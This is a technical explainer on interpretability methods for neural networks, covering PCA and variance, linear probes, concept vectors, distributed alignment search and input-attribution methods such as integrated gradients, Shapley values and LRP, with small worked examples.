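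| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that predicts which cases are harmful. They calculated separate means for massive activations at the start of a text and for those elsewhere, because the two differ greatly in size. If we instead averaged the unit in our 1,000-token example over every position, we would get 2.5, and replacing 2,500 with 2.5 is almost the same as replacing it with zero.

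### How much variance does truth have?

Low-variance directions can also carry information that researchers care about. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and trained a linear probe on the labels to find the direction that best separates them. They then compared the variance along this "truth direction" with the variance along the largest direction perpendicular to it, at layer 25 of 32:

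| Statements | Truth direction | Largest perpendicular direction | True and false separate in a plot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, such as a city's country | 17.0% | 29.3% | Yes |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% | Yes |
| One-step arithmetic | 1.0% | 32.6% | Yes |
| Two-step arithmetic | 0.7% | 36.0% | Mostly mixed |
| Counting cities in a list of five | 1.1% | 42.6% | Almost entirely mixed |

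For one-step arithmetic, the direction that separates right from wrong answers has about a thirtieth of the variance of the largest perpendicular direction, so a researcher who looked only at the top component could easily miss it. But it still has 1% of the total variance, far more than the 0.02% that an average direction has in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

The share of variance alone isn't enough to tell how well a direction separates true statements from false ones. The counting task has a slightly larger share than one-step arithmetic, but its true and false statements overlap almost completely. Everything that moves the activations along a direction adds to the variance, and truth may account for only part of it. The share also depends on the dataset. For pairs of facts joined by "and", the truth direction has more variance than any direction perpendicular to it, so PCA would probably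 have found something close to it without labels. Poulis and colleagues did not study the model's answers, so their results show that the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

### Keeping only the top components

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested the top components of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by discarding everything else. He projected the residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 onto its leading principal components and measured perplexity:

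| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Discarding even the last 0.1% of the variance triples the perplexity. Massive activations may explain much of this. Salfati found that two dimensions hold 90% of the variance after block 3, and Sun and colleagues list GPT-2 among the models with massive activations at the first token. If a few directions mostly separate the first token from the rest, the small remaining variance holds the differences between ordinary words. Salfati did not test this explanation.

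The experiment shows that the discarded directions matter, but the kept ones may matter too. In the example where y = first unit + 2 × second unit, keeping only the first component lowers the output variance from 13 to 9, and all of the remaining 9 comes from that component. Testing whether the kept directions matter would require removing them and leaving the rest in place.

Salfati claims more broadly that high-variance directions are almost completely unrelated to predictive ones. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, he used canonical correlation analysis to find the 128 directions at one block that best predict the activations at the last block. These overlapped with the top 128 principal components by only 4%. But the low overlap is not surprising, because canonical correlation analysis ignores variance by design, and two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about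 3%.

His data don't support his other argument. He defines a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity, and reports that GPT-2 is about equally sensitive to small changes in every direction. He concludes that importance is spread broadly, but if sensitivity is equal everywhere, importance must be as concentrated as variance. The preprint has a single author, who works at a company, and the perplexities come from only 16 text samples. The small sample can't explain a rise in perplexity from 47 to 3,441, but the general claim needs better evidence.

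### Evidence from an image classifier

Variance was a better guide to importance in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) ablated its principal components cumulatively, starting with the highest variance, and did the same with its individual neurons. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing the top neurons. The components also described the activations much more compactly. In the first fully connected layer, explaining 80% of the variance took 42 components or 2,782 neurons.

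This is evidence that AlexNet depends on its high-variance directions. However, each top component holds far more variance than each top neuron, so ablating components removed much more of the activations at each step. The comparison therefore supports components over neurons as units of explanation, but doesn't show whether a particular low-variance component is safe to ignore.

The researchers also asked 22 people to look at pictures arranged along a component or a neuron. Each person saw the pictures in the correct order and in a shuffled order, and had to pick the version that changed smoothly from left to right. In every layer, people did better on average with components than with neurons. The test measures whether people can see a pattern, which is easier than naming it correctly or predicting what the network will do.

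An older experiment suggests that neurons are still easier to interpret than arbitrary directions. *Network Dissection* (2017) counted the distinct visual concepts that matched individual units in one layer of AlexNet, and found 80% fewer after rotating the layer's space at random. The next layer can reverse such a rotation and leave the network's answers unchanged, so whether a direction is useful to a human observer is a separate question from whether it is useful to the network. The two AlexNet studies are compatible because principal components are not random directions and the studies measured interpretability differently.

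### When variance is a fair guide

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, in one special case, the top principal components are the best few directions to keep for preserving a network's predictions. The later layers must preserve distances, and the network's predictions must match the labels exactly. Preserving distances means that moving an activation vector by a given amount moves the output by the same amount, whichever way the vector moves. The squared sensitivities in our formula are then all equal, so ranking directions by variance also ranks them by their effect.

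The paper acknowledges that these conditions are extremely strict. A useful classifier usually violates them, as the cat classifier did by giving brightness little weight. But variance becomes a better guide as the sensitivities become more equal. Researchers can also make it more reliable, for example by using sentences that share a template and differ mainly in the property of interest, and by analyzing the opening tokens separately.

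Ignoring variance altogether would also be a problem, because many low-variance directions are noise, and a method that treated every direction equally would mostly find those. For example, the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained on an easy and a hard feature has only two outputs, so only two dimensions of its last layer affect its behavior.

In the last layer, a researcher can answer this directly by multiplying each direction's variance by its squared sensitivity. Earlier layers require experiments, and it helps to test both removing the top components and keeping only those. Removing a component shows whether the network needs it, but researchers usually choose what to remove with PCA or a similar tool, so they may never test an important direction with little variance. Keeping only the top components can reveal that omission. If performance collapses, as it did in GPT-2, the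 network must be using something outside those components, even if nobody has identified it yet.

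## How do labelled examples pick out a direction?

PCA can't be told to look for a particular property. A researcher who already has one in mind, such as whether a text is a question, can label some examples and look for a direction that goes with the labels. There are several ways to do this, and they can return different directions from the same activations. Suppose a layer's first unit responds both to questions and to length, while its second unit responds only to length:

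| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short statement | 0 | 0 |
| Long statement | 4 | 4 |
| Short question | 2 | 0 |
| Long question | 6 | 4 |

The first principal component is (0.75, 0.66), which mostly measures length and explains 95% of the variance.

### Difference in means

The simplest method that uses labels subtracts one average from another:

difference = mean of examples with the property − mean of examples without it

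The questions have a mean of (4, 2) and the statements have a mean of (2, 2). The difference is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0).

This method needs a yes-or-no label for every example and assumes that, on average, the two groups differ only in the property. If we had only the short statement and the long question, the difference would be (6, 4), which mixes the effect of being a question with the effect of being long. Adding more short statements and long questions would not separate the two effects.

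The difference in means describes how the activations change with the property, but it may be a poor classifier. The projections onto (1, 0) are 0 and 4 for the statements and 2 and 6 for the questions, so no threshold separates the two groups.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a model trained to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activations:

prediction = w · x + b

Here x is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For numerical labels, such as a birth year, least squares finds the w and b with the smallest average squared error. For yes-or-no labels, researchers often use logistic regression, which converts the sum z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable. In both cases, the probe's direction is w scaled to length 1.

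If we label each question 2 and each statement 0, the weights (1, −1) predict all four labels exactly. The probe's direction is therefore (0.71, −0.71), which is 45 degrees from the difference in means.

A probe assumes only that some weighted sum of activations gives the label, and training will use any property that helps predict the label, including those that merely accompany it. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A probe that detected whether a city and a country belong together would produce the same results. Without negated examples, the labels fit that property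 as well as they fit truth.

### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) adapted probes to let people test their own concepts on an image classifier. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to distinguish the two sets by their activations in one layer, and the concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them.

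The user only has to find examples of the concept, not label anything else, and some experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. The method assumes that few of the random pictures contain the concept and that the two sets don't differ systematically in other ways. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs showed people in suits.

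The researchers measure how sensitive a class's score is to a concept by taking the dot product of the concept's vector and the score's gradient. In the cat classifier from the first section, the gradient was (0.1, 2), so a concept along (0.6, 0.8) would have a sensitivity of 0.06 + 1.6 = 1.66. Because the sensitivity is positive, a small step in that direction raises the cat score. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the fraction of a class's pictures for which the sensitivity is positive, regardless of how large it is.

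Even two random sets of pictures will produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. Stripes passed this test for zebras, and the color red passed it for fire engines.

### PCA on pairwise differences

*Linear artificial tomography*, introduced in *Representation Engineering* (2023), finds a direction from the differences between pairs of activation vectors. To study honesty, a researcher might tell a language model to pretend to be an honest person, then a dishonest one, and record its activations on the same text under each instruction. For a concept such as truthfulness, the researcher uses a template to ask the model how much truthfulness each text contains, records the vector at the last token and pairs up the texts. The method subtracts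 one vector in each pair from the other, normalizes the differences and takes their first principal component as the direction. According to the paper, 5 to 128 examples are typically enough.

Subtracting one member of a pair from the other removes whatever they share. In our example, the short question minus the short statement is (2, 0), and so is the long question minus the long statement. But PCA begins by subtracting the mean, which would reduce both differences to zero, so for pairs like these the method first reverses the sign of every other difference. This gives (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the first component is (1, 0).

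The paper calls the method unsupervised because it needs labels only to decide which end of the direction means "more." For honesty, however, the two instructions effectively label the pairs. The paper also reports that random pairs often work well for concepts. This is surprising because the difference between two independently chosen vectors has twice the covariance of a single vector. Apart from the effect of normalizing each difference, random pairs therefore give the same components as ordinary PCA, and in our example the first component would be length. Random pairs can find a concept only if it is the largest source of variation, so the template has to make the concept vary more than anything else.

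### Why a probe's weights differ from a feature's pattern

In our example, the probe gives unit 2 a weight of −1, although unit 2 contains no information about whether a text is a question. The weight helps the probe by cancelling the effect of length on unit 1. A researcher who assumed that large weights show where the network represents questions would be wrong about unit 2.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described this problem in brain recordings, where a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue. They call the weights a filter, and the way a signal appears across the measurements its pattern. In one of their examples, the best classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. This raises the correlation with the correct label from 0.83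 to 0.92 because the two channels share noise.

They also show how to calculate the pattern from the filter. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

pattern = Cw / (variance of w · x)

In our example, the variances are 5 and 4 and the covariance is 4, so Cw is (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The variance of the predictions is 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), the same direction as the difference in means. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues show in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) that the pattern for a yes-or-no label always reduces to the difference in means. The filter and the pattern are guaranteed to point in the same direction only when the activations vary equally in every direction, as they do after whitening.

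The difference between the probe's direction and the pattern matters when researchers try to remove a property. If we remove the probe's direction from our four vectors, the questions still average 4.24 along the perpendicular direction, while the statements average 2.83. If we remove the pattern instead, only unit 2 remains, and its average is the same for both groups. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) makes the general point that removing a probe's direction defeats only that probe, whereas removing the pattern removes all the linear information about the property.

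Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of direction on image classifiers. They added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and changed body parts on computer-generated birds to make matching pictures with and without each concept. In every convolutional layer of one model, VGG16, the difference in means was closer to the change the concept caused in the activations. The linear classifier's weights were better at separating the pictures. Both results match the theory, since each method did better at the task it was designed for.

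### Predicting a property and using it

A probe can predict a property perfectly even if the network doesn't use that property, and changing the activations along the probe's direction won't always reveal this. If our example network's output were 2 × unit 2, it would depend only on length, but pushing the activations along (0.71, −0.71) would still change the output, because the push also changes unit 2. Researchers therefore need to check that the output changes as it would if the network used the property.

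Directions that classify examples equally well can have different effects when added to a model's activations. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) tested truth directions in LLaMA-2 models by adding them to the activations for false statements, or subtracting them from those for true statements, and measuring how the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" changed. The difference-in-means direction had a larger effect than the logistic regression direction in seven of eight conditions, although the two classified statements about equally well. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit, repeated the difference-in-means test on one set of statements. Adding the direction closed 88% of the gap between false and true statements, and subtracting it closed 98%, close to the original 85% and 97%.

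*The Geometry of Truth* found that a direction derived from likely and unlikely text classified truth poorly but was surprisingly effective at changing the model's answers. One possible reason is that the true statements in the test were usually also more probable.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that intervening along most directions that predicted truth in only one domain made the model slightly favor correct answers, while intervening along the direction that predicted truth across domains had the opposite effect. The average effects were small, at 0.05 and −0.07 in log-probability. The paper suggests that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

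### Distributed alignment search

If the goal is a direction the network uses, a researcher can search for one by intervening. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search, which is activation patching along learned directions. The researcher first proposes a value that the network might compute on the way to its answer. The method then runs the network on a "base" input and a "source" input and replaces the base vector's projection onto a direction v with the source's:

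new vector = base + (v · source − v · base)v

The rest of the network runs on the new vector. If v represents the proposed value, the output should be what the network would give if only that value had changed. The search measures the error and adjusts v by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights fixed. To look for several directions at once, the search learns a rotation of the whole space and swaps some of the rotated coordinates. The researcher has to choose how many coordinates to swap, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that learns the number.

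Suppose our example network's output is unit 1 − unit 2, which is 2 for questions and 0 for statements. The base is the short statement, (0, 0), and the source is the long question, (6, 4). Swapping along (1, 0) gives (6, 0) and an output of 6, which is wrong because the swap also copies the effect of length on unit 1. Swapping along (0.71, −0.71) gives (1, −1) and the correct output of 2. The search would therefore choose the probe's direction. That direction is a filter, but it is the right answer here because the network happens to combine the two units just as the probe does.

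Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to determine whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. They proposed that the network first computes whether each pair matches. In the best case, swaps along the learned directions gave the predicted output 100% of the time, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached 60%.

Two of their other results are reasons for caution. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, they found a set of directions that appeared to represent whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car." The swaps again worked perfectly, but a second search split these directions into two parts, each representing the identity of one word, so the model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The researchers also ran the search on untrained networks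 that performed at chance. The search failed on small networks, but its success rate rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the input, because there were more random directions to choose from. The success rates for the trained networks were measured on the same examples the search used, so they may be somewhat too high.

### Why quiet directions can dominate a probe

Distributed alignment search takes a lot of compute because every training step requires running the network. A probe takes much less. Training the probe with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty for large weights, can bring its direction closer to one the network uses.

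To see its effect, we can describe each activation vector by its scores on the principal components. Let zⱼ be example j's score on one component and fⱼ its label, both centered. Scores on different components are uncorrelated, so the probe's total error splits into a separate problem for each component. For one component with weight w, ridge regression minimizes

Σ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero:

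2Σzⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ) + 2λw = 0

Solving for w and dividing the top and bottom by the number of examples, n, gives

w = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

Without a penalty, a tiny variance can produce a huge weight. Compare a quiet component with a loud one:

| Component | Covariance with label | Variance | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.10 |
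| Loud | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Without the penalty, the probe points almost entirely along the quiet component. The penalty cuts that component's weight by a factor of 1,000 and barely changes the loud component's. The quiet component's correlation with the label is twice as strong as the loud one's, but ridge regression discards that information because using it requires such a large weight.

Often the information is not real. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, point out that a component unrelated to the label will still have a small covariance with it by chance. Without a penalty, its weight is typically about

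standard deviation of label / (standard deviation of component × √n)

With 8,000 examples and a label whose standard deviation is 1, a component unrelated to the label gets a weight of about 1.1 if its own standard deviation is 0.01, but only 0.006 if it is 2. A large model has thousands of components, and those with low variance can dominate the probe's direction.

If the penalty λ is very large, the variances hardly matter and each weight becomes proportional to its component's covariance with the label. The probe then points in the direction of the pattern, which for yes-or-no labels is the direction of the difference in means. Raising λ therefore turns the probe gradually from the filter towards the pattern. A high-variance component that has no covariance with the label still gets no weight.

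### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested whether the penalty helps by probing Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 named people. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name in layer 8, and used the prompt "[name] was born in 19" to read the model's expected decade from the probabilities of the next digit. They then swapped the projection along a direction from one person to another, as in distributed alignment search. The intervention loss is the squared difference, in decades, between the model's new expectation and the second person's actual decade:

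| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to search direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The probe without a penalty has the lowest prediction error, but its intervention loss of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. The other two directions roughly halve the loss, although a loss of 7.1 still means a typical error of 2.7 decades, down from 3.7.

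The researchers fitted these probes and measured their errors on the same people. When they held out 20% of the data, the prediction error of the probe without a penalty rose to 0.38, while the ridge probe's was 0.28. The probe without a penalty was therefore best only on the data it was trained on, and an ordinary held-out test would have shown this.

They also chose the ridge penalty by trying a range of values and keeping the one that gave the lowest intervention loss. The ridge probe's score of 7.1 is partly due to that choice, and choosing the penalty by prediction error might not work as well. But they chose among only about a dozen probes, each fitted without any interventions, so the selection can't easily explain why one of them lies so close to the direction from distributed alignment search.

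In the paper's other experiment, on a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the probe without a penalty predicted held-out data about ten times better than the ridge probe, yet intervening along its directions had almost no effect. Testing on held-out data therefore did not reveal the problem. In the main version of this experiment, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92% of the probe's squared weight. Variance that small could be little more than rounding error, so this result may be better evidence of the danger of fitting a probe without a penalty than of what networks represent. The paper tests only one large model, and its theory covers least squares rather than the logistic regression that most probing studies use.

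PCA gives too much importance to high-variance directions, and a probe without a penalty can give too much to low-variance ones. In the birth-year experiment, the top principal component had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, which gave that component little weight. The direction from the probe without a penalty had a variance of only 0.02. Since neither high nor low variance identified the useful direction, Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and choosing between them by intervention. Doing this on held-out examples would also show how much of the improvement comes from the choice itself.

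## Which parts of the input made an internal direction active?

PCA and probes return a direction, but they don't explain why a particular text scores high along it. A truth probe might respond to a claim as a whole or only to the name of a city. To find out which, a researcher has to trace the activation back to the input.

Most methods for doing this were designed to explain outputs, such as the score for "cat". All they need is a single number that depends on the input, and the projection onto a direction is such a number:

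h(x) = v · a(x)

Here x is the input, a(x) is the activation vector it produces in one layer, and v is the direction. We compute the gradient of h with respect to the input by starting the backward pass at that layer instead of at the output. The later layers don't affect the scores, so the scores can't show whether the network uses the direction.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language model that reads a harassment report quoting a toxic message and predicts that the platform "removed" it. Explaining the word "removed" would not directly explain how the model recognized the message as toxic, so they explain the score of a toxicity probe instead.

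The methods below can give different answers even for a very simple function. Suppose x₁ is 1 if a text contains the word "New" and 0 if it doesn't, x₂ does the same for "York", and the activation along our direction is

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This is 1 if the text contains both words and 0 otherwise. We want to know how much each word contributed at the input (1, 1), where both are present.

### Gradient times input

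The quickest method multiplies each input by the gradient of h with respect to it. At (1, 1), a small increase in either input raises h by the same amount, so both gradients are 1. Both inputs are also 1, so each word gets a score of 1.

The scores add up to 2, but h is only 1, because the method leaves out the constant −1. The scores are therefore not shares of the activation. Each score does correctly predict the effect of removing its word, since removing either word would lower h from 1 to 0.

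Gradient times input can also understate an input's contribution. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0 even though x alone raised the function from 0 to 1. They found that gradients tend to highlight irrelevant parts of photographs for this reason.

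### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. The path is a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, and the score of input i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂h/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average gradient as α goes from 0, at the baseline, to 1, at the input.

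With (0, 0) as the baseline, the path in our example runs through the points (α, α). Along this path, h is max(0, 2α − 1), which stays at 0 until α reaches 0.5. Both gradients are therefore 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, so each averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by each input's change of 1 gives each word an attribution of 0.5.

These scores add up to 1, which is h at the input minus h at the baseline. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness. A small step dα moves each input by (xᵢ − xᵢ′)dα, and h changes by the sum of these movements, each multiplied by its gradient. Adding up all the steps gives the total change in h. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in h shows whether the computer has used enough of them.

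### What the baseline changes

Now suppose the baseline is (1, 0), a text that contains "New" but not "York". Along the path (1, α), h equals α, so both gradients are 1. But x₁ doesn't change, so "New" gets an attribution of 0 and "York" gets 1.

| Baseline | Score for "New" | Score for "York" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word, (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only "New", (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only "York", (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
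| Average over all four possible texts | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Every row is correct, but each uses a different comparison. The first explains why the direction is more active than it would be without either word. The second explains why it is more active than for a text about a new car. "New" scores 0 there because both texts contain it, so the score doesn't mean that the word is irrelevant.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. Here h is 0 at all three single baselines, so this recommendation doesn't determine which one to use. For an internal direction, a projection of zero may also have no special meaning. It is safer to read the scores as explaining a difference from the baseline.

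For images, the usual baseline was a black picture. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that any black pixel then gets a score of zero, since it doesn't differ from the baseline. This is a problem when the black pixels matter, as in a photograph of a blackbird. Other researchers have tried averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline, or from many training images. This avoids relying on one arbitrary baseline, but the scores then add up to the difference between the input's activation and the average activation over the baselines. In our example the average of h over the four texts is 0.25, so the scores add up to 0.75.

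Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only methods that add up gradients along a path meet a few reasonable requirements, including completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this is false for neural networks. Sundararajan and colleagues took the result from economics, where it is used to divide a project's cost among its users. The economic theorem assumes that more demand never lowers the cost, whereas an input to a network can push an activation down as well as up. Lundstrom and colleagues restored the result by adding another requirement, but it still allows many paths. The straight line is the simplest, but choosing it is partly a convention.

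### Shapley values

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide a total among the players who produced it together. In a network, the method starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. It credits each input with the change in h when that input is switched, then averages this credit over every possible order.

In our example, we start from (0, 0) and can add the two words in either order. If we add "New" first, h stays at 0, and adding "York" then raises it to 1, so "York" gets all the credit. In the other order, "New" gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each word gets 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients.

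Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the function stays at 0 until both inputs have been switched from their baseline values to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

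The same function shows how unstable integrated gradients can be. At (1, 1.01) all the credit goes to x₁, and at (1.01, 1) it all goes to x₂, although the inputs are almost identical. Shapley values barely change between the two points. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which integrated gradients can be this sensitive.

The main drawback of Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. Calculating them exactly means running the network on every combination of actual and baseline inputs, about a million runs for 20 tokens. Researchers usually sample only some of the orders in which inputs can be switched from baseline to actual, but a single order for a 100-by-100-pixel image still takes 10,000 runs. Many of the combinations are also unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to them in unusual ways.

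### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the activation by working backwards through the layers. It starts with the value of h, called relevance, and splits it among the units in the previous layer. It then splits each unit's share in the same way until it reaches the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the principle as conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer should add up to the same total.

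Each kind of layer needs its own rule. A nonlinear function that acts on one unit, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, passes the relevance back unchanged. A weighted sum z divides it in proportion to what each term contributed:

relevance of input i = (xᵢwᵢ / z) × relevance of z

In our example h is 1, so the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 also has a relevance of 1. Its three terms are 1, 1 and −1, and z is 1, so each word gets a relevance of 1 and the constant gets −1. These add up to 1 only if we count the constant. The words' scores are the same as for gradient times input.

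Another common rule ignores negative terms and divides the relevance among the positive ones. Each word then gets 0.5. This looks like the better answer, but it depends on how the network computes h. Suppose an earlier layer calculates x₁ + x₂ and two copies of x₁, and the unit adds one copy and subtracts the other:

h = max(0, (x₁ + x₂) + x₁ − x₁ − 1)

The function is the same as before, but the positive terms are now 2 and 1, so x₁ + x₂ gets two thirds of the relevance and the extra copy of x₁ gets the remaining third. The two words split the relevance of x₁ + x₂ equally, so "New" ends up with 0.67 and "York" with 0.33. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize LRP because two networks that always give the same outputs can get different explanations. This is less clearly a fault if the aim is to describe the computation inside one network.

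One reason to still use LRP is that it keeps total relevance fixed, whereas gradients can shrink or explode as they pass through many layers (*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, 2026). LRP also takes only one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes one version of LRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient.

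Transformers are harder because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and there is no obvious way to split the relevance between them. Early versions of LRP for transformers didn't pass relevance through the feedforward blocks. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LRP* that existing versions also ignored each token's position, which broke conservation. They fixed this by treating every input as a pair, a token and its position. Recent studies mostly use AttnLRP, a set of rules for attention published in 2024. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses LRP to explain the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens, and the same procedure could start from a projection onto a direction.

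### Explaining a whole activation vector

A researcher may want to know which input features produced the whole activation vector, not just its component along one direction. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) extends integrated gradients to this case. Its integrated Jacobian applies the formula to every unit, so each input feature gets a vector instead of a single score. These vectors add up to the change in the activation vector from the baseline.

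Suppose our layer has a second unit whose activation is 2x₁. The activation vector is (1, 2) at the input (1, 1) and (0, 0) at the baseline (0, 0). Each word contributes 0.5 to the first unit, as before, while "New" contributes 2 to the second unit and "York" contributes 0. The integrated Jacobian is therefore (0.5, 2) for "New" and (0.5, 0) for "York", which add up to (1, 2).

To get a score for any direction, we project these vectors onto it. The direction (1, 0) gives 0.5 and 0.5, as we already knew. If we have no direction in mind, Crabbé and colleagues suggest projecting onto the total change and dividing by its squared length, so that the scores add up to 1:

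- "New": (0.5 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 0.9
- "York": (0.5 × 1 + 0 × 2) / 5 = 0.1

*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) introduced a later method that works with any attribution method that handles each function in a sum separately, including Shapley values. It uses the activation vector for the input of interest, a(x), as a fixed direction and explains the dot product a(x) · a(x̃) as the input x̃ varies. If the attribution method satisfies completeness, the scores add up to the squared length of a(x) minus a constant for the baseline. In our example, the scores are 4.5 and 0.5, for a total of 5.

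Both methods give most of the credit to inputs that affect the largest activations. "New" gets 90% mainly because the second unit has a wider range, and rescaling that unit would change the result. In a language model where a few units have massive activations, the scores might mostly explain those units. Subtracting the activations at a suitable baseline, or whitening the model's activations first, would reduce the problem.

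Crabbé and colleagues tested the integrated Jacobian on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They approximated the activation vector of one image by mixing the vectors of others, blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in those other images, and measured how much worse the approximation became. When they blacked out only a few pixels, the ones chosen by their method worsened the approximation more than those chosen by integrated gradients computed for the output. With more pixels, the two methods were equivalent. We would expect this result because only their method was aimed at the activation vector.

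### Variance over inputs

All the methods so far explain one input at a time. Variance-based sensitivity analysis asks which inputs explain the differences in h across a whole population. It uses Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of input i is

Var(E[h | xᵢ]) / Var(h)

E[h | xᵢ] is the average of h when we know xᵢ but not the other inputs. If knowing xᵢ helps us predict h well, this average varies a lot with xᵢ and the index is high.

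Suppose each word is present in half of all texts, independently of the other. Then h is 1 in a quarter of texts, so its variance is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. h averages ½ when "New" is present and is 0 when it is absent. These two averages are equally common, so their variance is 1/16. The index for "New" is therefore (1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3, and the index for "York" is the same. The remaining third comes from their interaction, because each word affects h only when the other is present.

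PCA compares the variance of h with the variance along other directions in the layer, whereas Sobol indices take one direction as given and divide its variance among the inputs. If we multiplied h by 10, its share of the layer's variance could become much larger, but its Sobol indices would still be 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3.

The indices depend on how common each input is. If "New" appeared in 90% of texts and "York" in 10%, the index for "New" would be about 1% and the index for "York" about 89%. The rarer word has the higher index because its presence usually determines whether both words appear.

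The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent, which words rarely are. If every text contained either both words or neither, knowing whether one was present would be enough to determine h. Each word's index would then be 100%, and the two would add up to 200%. Sobol indices therefore work better for inputs that a researcher can vary independently, such as the slots in a sentence template, than for ordinary text.

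### Choices for text

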